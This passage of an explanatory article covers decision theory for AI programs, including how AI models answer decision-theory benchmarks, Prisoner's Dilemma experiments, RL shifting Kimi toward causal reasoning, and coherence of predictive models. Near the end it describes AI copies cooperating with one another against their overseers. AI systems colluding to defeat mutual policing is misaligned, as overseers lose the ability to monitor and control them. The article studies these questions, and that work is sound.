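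If the seller has also copied the random-number generator that schedules the trials, she foresees them and leaves the chosen box empty. The program then has no reason to start buying again, and its trials cost it about $10 over 1,000 offers. Being more predictable makes its behaviour more stable in this case.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents* cites the 2021 result as a reason to evaluate whole policies instead of learning a value for each act. It presents an agent that does this using the worst-case rule for sets of probabilities.

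### What language models say

The designers of a language model don't usually give it a decision theory, so researchers have to test which theory its answers fit. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions for this purpose, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the set has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, including questions about what a given theory recommends. Random guessing would get 40 per cent right. Another 130 questions test a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

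The 2024 study found that more capable models were more likely to favour one-boxing. Kundu and colleagues quote a similar finding from Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.7, in which greater capability went with attitudes more favourable to EDT.

A high score for EDT on these questions does not show that a model follows EDT, because FDT usually gives the same answers. The researcher Cooper examined 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the EDT answer. In Cooper's view, EDT and FDT agree on 13 of them, so most of these departures do not suggest that the model prefers FDT.

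Cooper left out some questions because they also test something else. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about the model, includes one about whether an assistant must warn a user after noticing that the user's machine-learning program will produce an agent that behaves more in line with CDT than with EDT. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times. This counts as the causal answer, but one could give it without having any view about CDT.

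*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports an informal test of seven models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven chose one box in Newcomb's problem and gave the thirder answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. If they choose one box for evidential reasons, they are open to Briggs's Dutch book, which exploits agents that combine evidential decision theory with the thirder answer.

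But their reasons are unclear. The test also replaced the million dollars with $1,001. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, the evidential values are then:

One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

EDT now favours taking both boxes, but only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to doing so. Grok calculated roughly the same values and still chose one box. The models that answered a further question, about a gene that causes both smoking and cancer, said they would smoke. CDT and FDT recommend smoking, but EDT, on a simple reading, does not. FDT fits the three sets of answers better than EDT does, but the test used only a few prompts, and the author warns that the prompts' wording may have affected the results.

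*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a research note on reinforcement learning (RL), reports that two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each chose FDT as the correct theory 100 times out of 100 when asked directly. A model that names a theory may still not apply it when it trades.

### What language models do

Kundu and colleagues tested behaviour more directly. They had nine models play a Prisoner's Dilemma and told each one how similar the other player was to it, from 0 to 100 per cent.

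The evidential argument for cooperating depends on how a player interprets this score. Suppose that two cooperators get $1 each and two defectors get nothing, while a lone defector gets $2 and a lone cooperator loses $1. If the other player makes the same choice with probability *s* and the opposite choice otherwise, the evidential values in dollars are:

Cooperate: *s* − (1 − *s*) = 2*s* − 1

Defect: 2 × (1 − *s*) = 2 − 2*s*

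Cooperating is better if *s* is above 75 per cent. But if a player assumes that the other will defect whenever it doesn't make the same choice, defecting is worth nothing, and cooperating is better if *s* is above 50 per cent. The models that worked this out usually made that assumption in their written reasoning.

Without information about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. Six of the nine models always defected at a similarity score of 0 and always cooperated at 100, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, but stopped cooperating at higher scores. The researchers sampled each decision only ten times, so small differences mean little.

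A model that cooperates because of a similarity score is vulnerable to deception, since a trader who could fake a high score might persuade it to cooperate and then defect against it. The Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise, and models that judged similarity for themselves tended to rate other models as very like them. Faking a score would be fraud rather than a Dutch book, because the model would have false information about the other player.

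Training can also change which theory a model favours. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 model, using the payoffs above as points. The model produced 16 answers to each prompt. Training scored each answer by the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15, and reinforced answers that scored above the group's average.

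If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, the average scores are:

Cooperate: (7 × 1 − 8 × 1) / 15 = −0.07

Defect: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 = 1.07

Training therefore strengthens defection in any mixed group. The scoring compares each answer with its alternatives while holding the other 15 answers fixed, as CDT would. If defection spreads to every answer, each scores 0, although each would have scored 1 if all had cooperated.

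After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory. On the attitude questions from DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The experimenters chose a simple set-up to produce the effect cheaply, and they think it very unlikely that companies train released models on games exactly like this one. They suspect that other multi-agent training could have a similar but weaker effect.

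More capable models therefore may not avoid the causal theorist's losses without help. The trend across models favours EDT, but a company could unintentionally push its model towards CDT. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* quotes a research proposal's warning that CDT makes AI systems "susceptible to acausal money pumps". The experiments on Kimi and on similarity scores are relevant to that warning, but they measured answers and moves in test games, and no real seller took money from a model.

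### Models that update inconsistently

A counterparty with a copy of a program can also look for a weakness unrelated to CDT or EDT. Many machine-learning models revise their predictions in ways that are inconsistent with their current ones. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calls a model coherent if its current prediction equals the average of its possible predictions after new data, weighted by the probabilities it assigns to that data.

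Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.6. It is about to read a barometer, and it considers a high and a low reading equally likely. After a high reading it will put the probability of rain at 0.3, and after a low one at 0.7. The average is 0.5, so the model is incoherent. If it has $110 and trades at prices that match its predictions, a bookie can exploit it as follows:

- The model pays $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains.
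- The bookie pays the model $50 for a promise. After reading the barometer, the model must pay him $100 times its new probability of rain.
- After the reading, the bookie buys the ticket back at the model's new price.

The first two trades leave the model with $100. If the new probability is 0.7, the model owes $70 on its promise and gets $70 for the ticket. If the new probability is 0.3, both amounts are $30. Either way, the model finishes with $100 and has lost $10.

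Reason and colleagues prove a limit on such losses. Let *D* be the largest difference between the probabilities that the current prediction and the average later prediction give to any event. The largest share of its wealth that the model can be made to lose for certain is:

*D* / (1 + *D*)

In the example, *D* is 0.1 and the limit is 1/11, which is exactly what the bookie takes. The limit never exceeds half the model's wealth. The proof applies only when the model's wealth must always cover the largest possible payments on everything it has sold, so a bookie who extended it credit could take more.

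The researchers measure incoherence by having a model generate imaginary data from its own predictions, update on the data and record its new predictions. They repeat this many times and calculate a ratio:

Ψ = (distance from the current prediction to the average later one)² / (average squared distance of later predictions from their average)

In the rain example, Ψ is 0.1² / 0.2², or 0.25. A coherent model has a Ψ of zero. The method needs no outside data, so a counterparty with a copy of the model could use the method to look for profitable bets.

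A separate test uses imaginary bets to check whether a model is coherent. The bets would make no profit on average against a coherent model, and a model counts as incoherent if the stake grows twentyfold. The test never rejected models that update exactly by the rules of probability.

To see whether incoherence affects decisions, the researchers compared two formulas for choosing which data to collect next. The formulas always agree for coherent models. For eight approximate models, they led to different choices in 26 to 80 per cent of decisions. How much harm a disagreement did depended mainly on the model's accuracy, not on how incoherent it was. TabPFN, a model for data in tables, made the best predictions on seven of eight datasets but was far less coherent than some less accurate models.

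These experiments did not include language models, although Reason and colleagues cite earlier evidence that they also depart from coherence when they learn from examples in a prompt. The results also don't bear on the choice between CDT and EDT, since a perfectly coherent program could still follow CDT and buy a box every time.

### What a designer can do

A designer writes a program before anyone copies it, so her decisions affect what a seller will later predict. Even by causal standards, she has a good reason not to give the program CDT's rule for buying boxes. She has several alternatives, but each has a drawback.

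The program's developer could have it choose a box at random, using a source that the seller can't copy, such as electrical noise in the hardware. She would have to build this in, because CDT never requires a random choice. The program would still lose money to a seller who expected it to choose randomly and left both boxes empty. Randomness also makes it harder for the company to reproduce a decision when something goes wrong. If the company stores the random numbers, it has to protect them as well as the code. A program that acts at random may also lose the chance to cooperate with agents that rely on its similarity to them.

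The designer could instead bind the program never to buy from a seller who may have forecast its choice. Unlike the buyer in the Opt-Out case, a program can be bound by a fixed rule, and a seller who reads the code can see it. The company must stop the program from rewriting the rule, or it offers no protection. A seller who foresees the refusal will put $3 in each box, so the rule also makes the program pass up a $2 profit every time.

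A more flexible approach is to have the program choose by policy. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* expresses the difference using an operation written "do", which means setting something from outside and seeing what changes as a result:

CDT: E[U | do(act), observations]

FDT: E[U | do(decision rule)]

Here E[U] is the expected value of the outcome. The formula for FDT uses a decision rule instead of an act and leaves out the observations. A program that chooses this way could handle schemes its designer never thought of, but it would sometimes act against what it can see, as in the case of the visible bomb.

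The timing of the copy matters too. If the seller copied the program last week, changing the program's decision rule today does not physically affect her copy. The program avoids the loss only if it treats the copy's choice as depending on the same decision, as FDT does. But the same reasoning would lead it to cooperate with other copies of itself. This could undermine AI safety proposals that rely on several systems policing one another, because the systems might cooperate against their overseers.

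Finally, the program could refuse all offers from known predictors. This would protect it from the seller of boxes, but the program would also turn down Newcomb's problem, which offers at least $1,000 for nothing. Most businesses forecast what their customers will do, so applying the rule strictly would prevent much ordinary trade. A predictor could also get around the rule by selling through someone else, since the program might not know who had filled the boxes.

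A narrower rule would let the program pay for something only if both CDT and EDT recommend paying. The program would then decline the boxes, because EDT recommends against buying them, and ignore the termite letter, because CDT recommends against paying. But it would also refuse some payments that leave one-boxers richer. If it had to pay $1,000 to take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, it would refuse because CDT recommends against paying, and it would probably miss out on the million.
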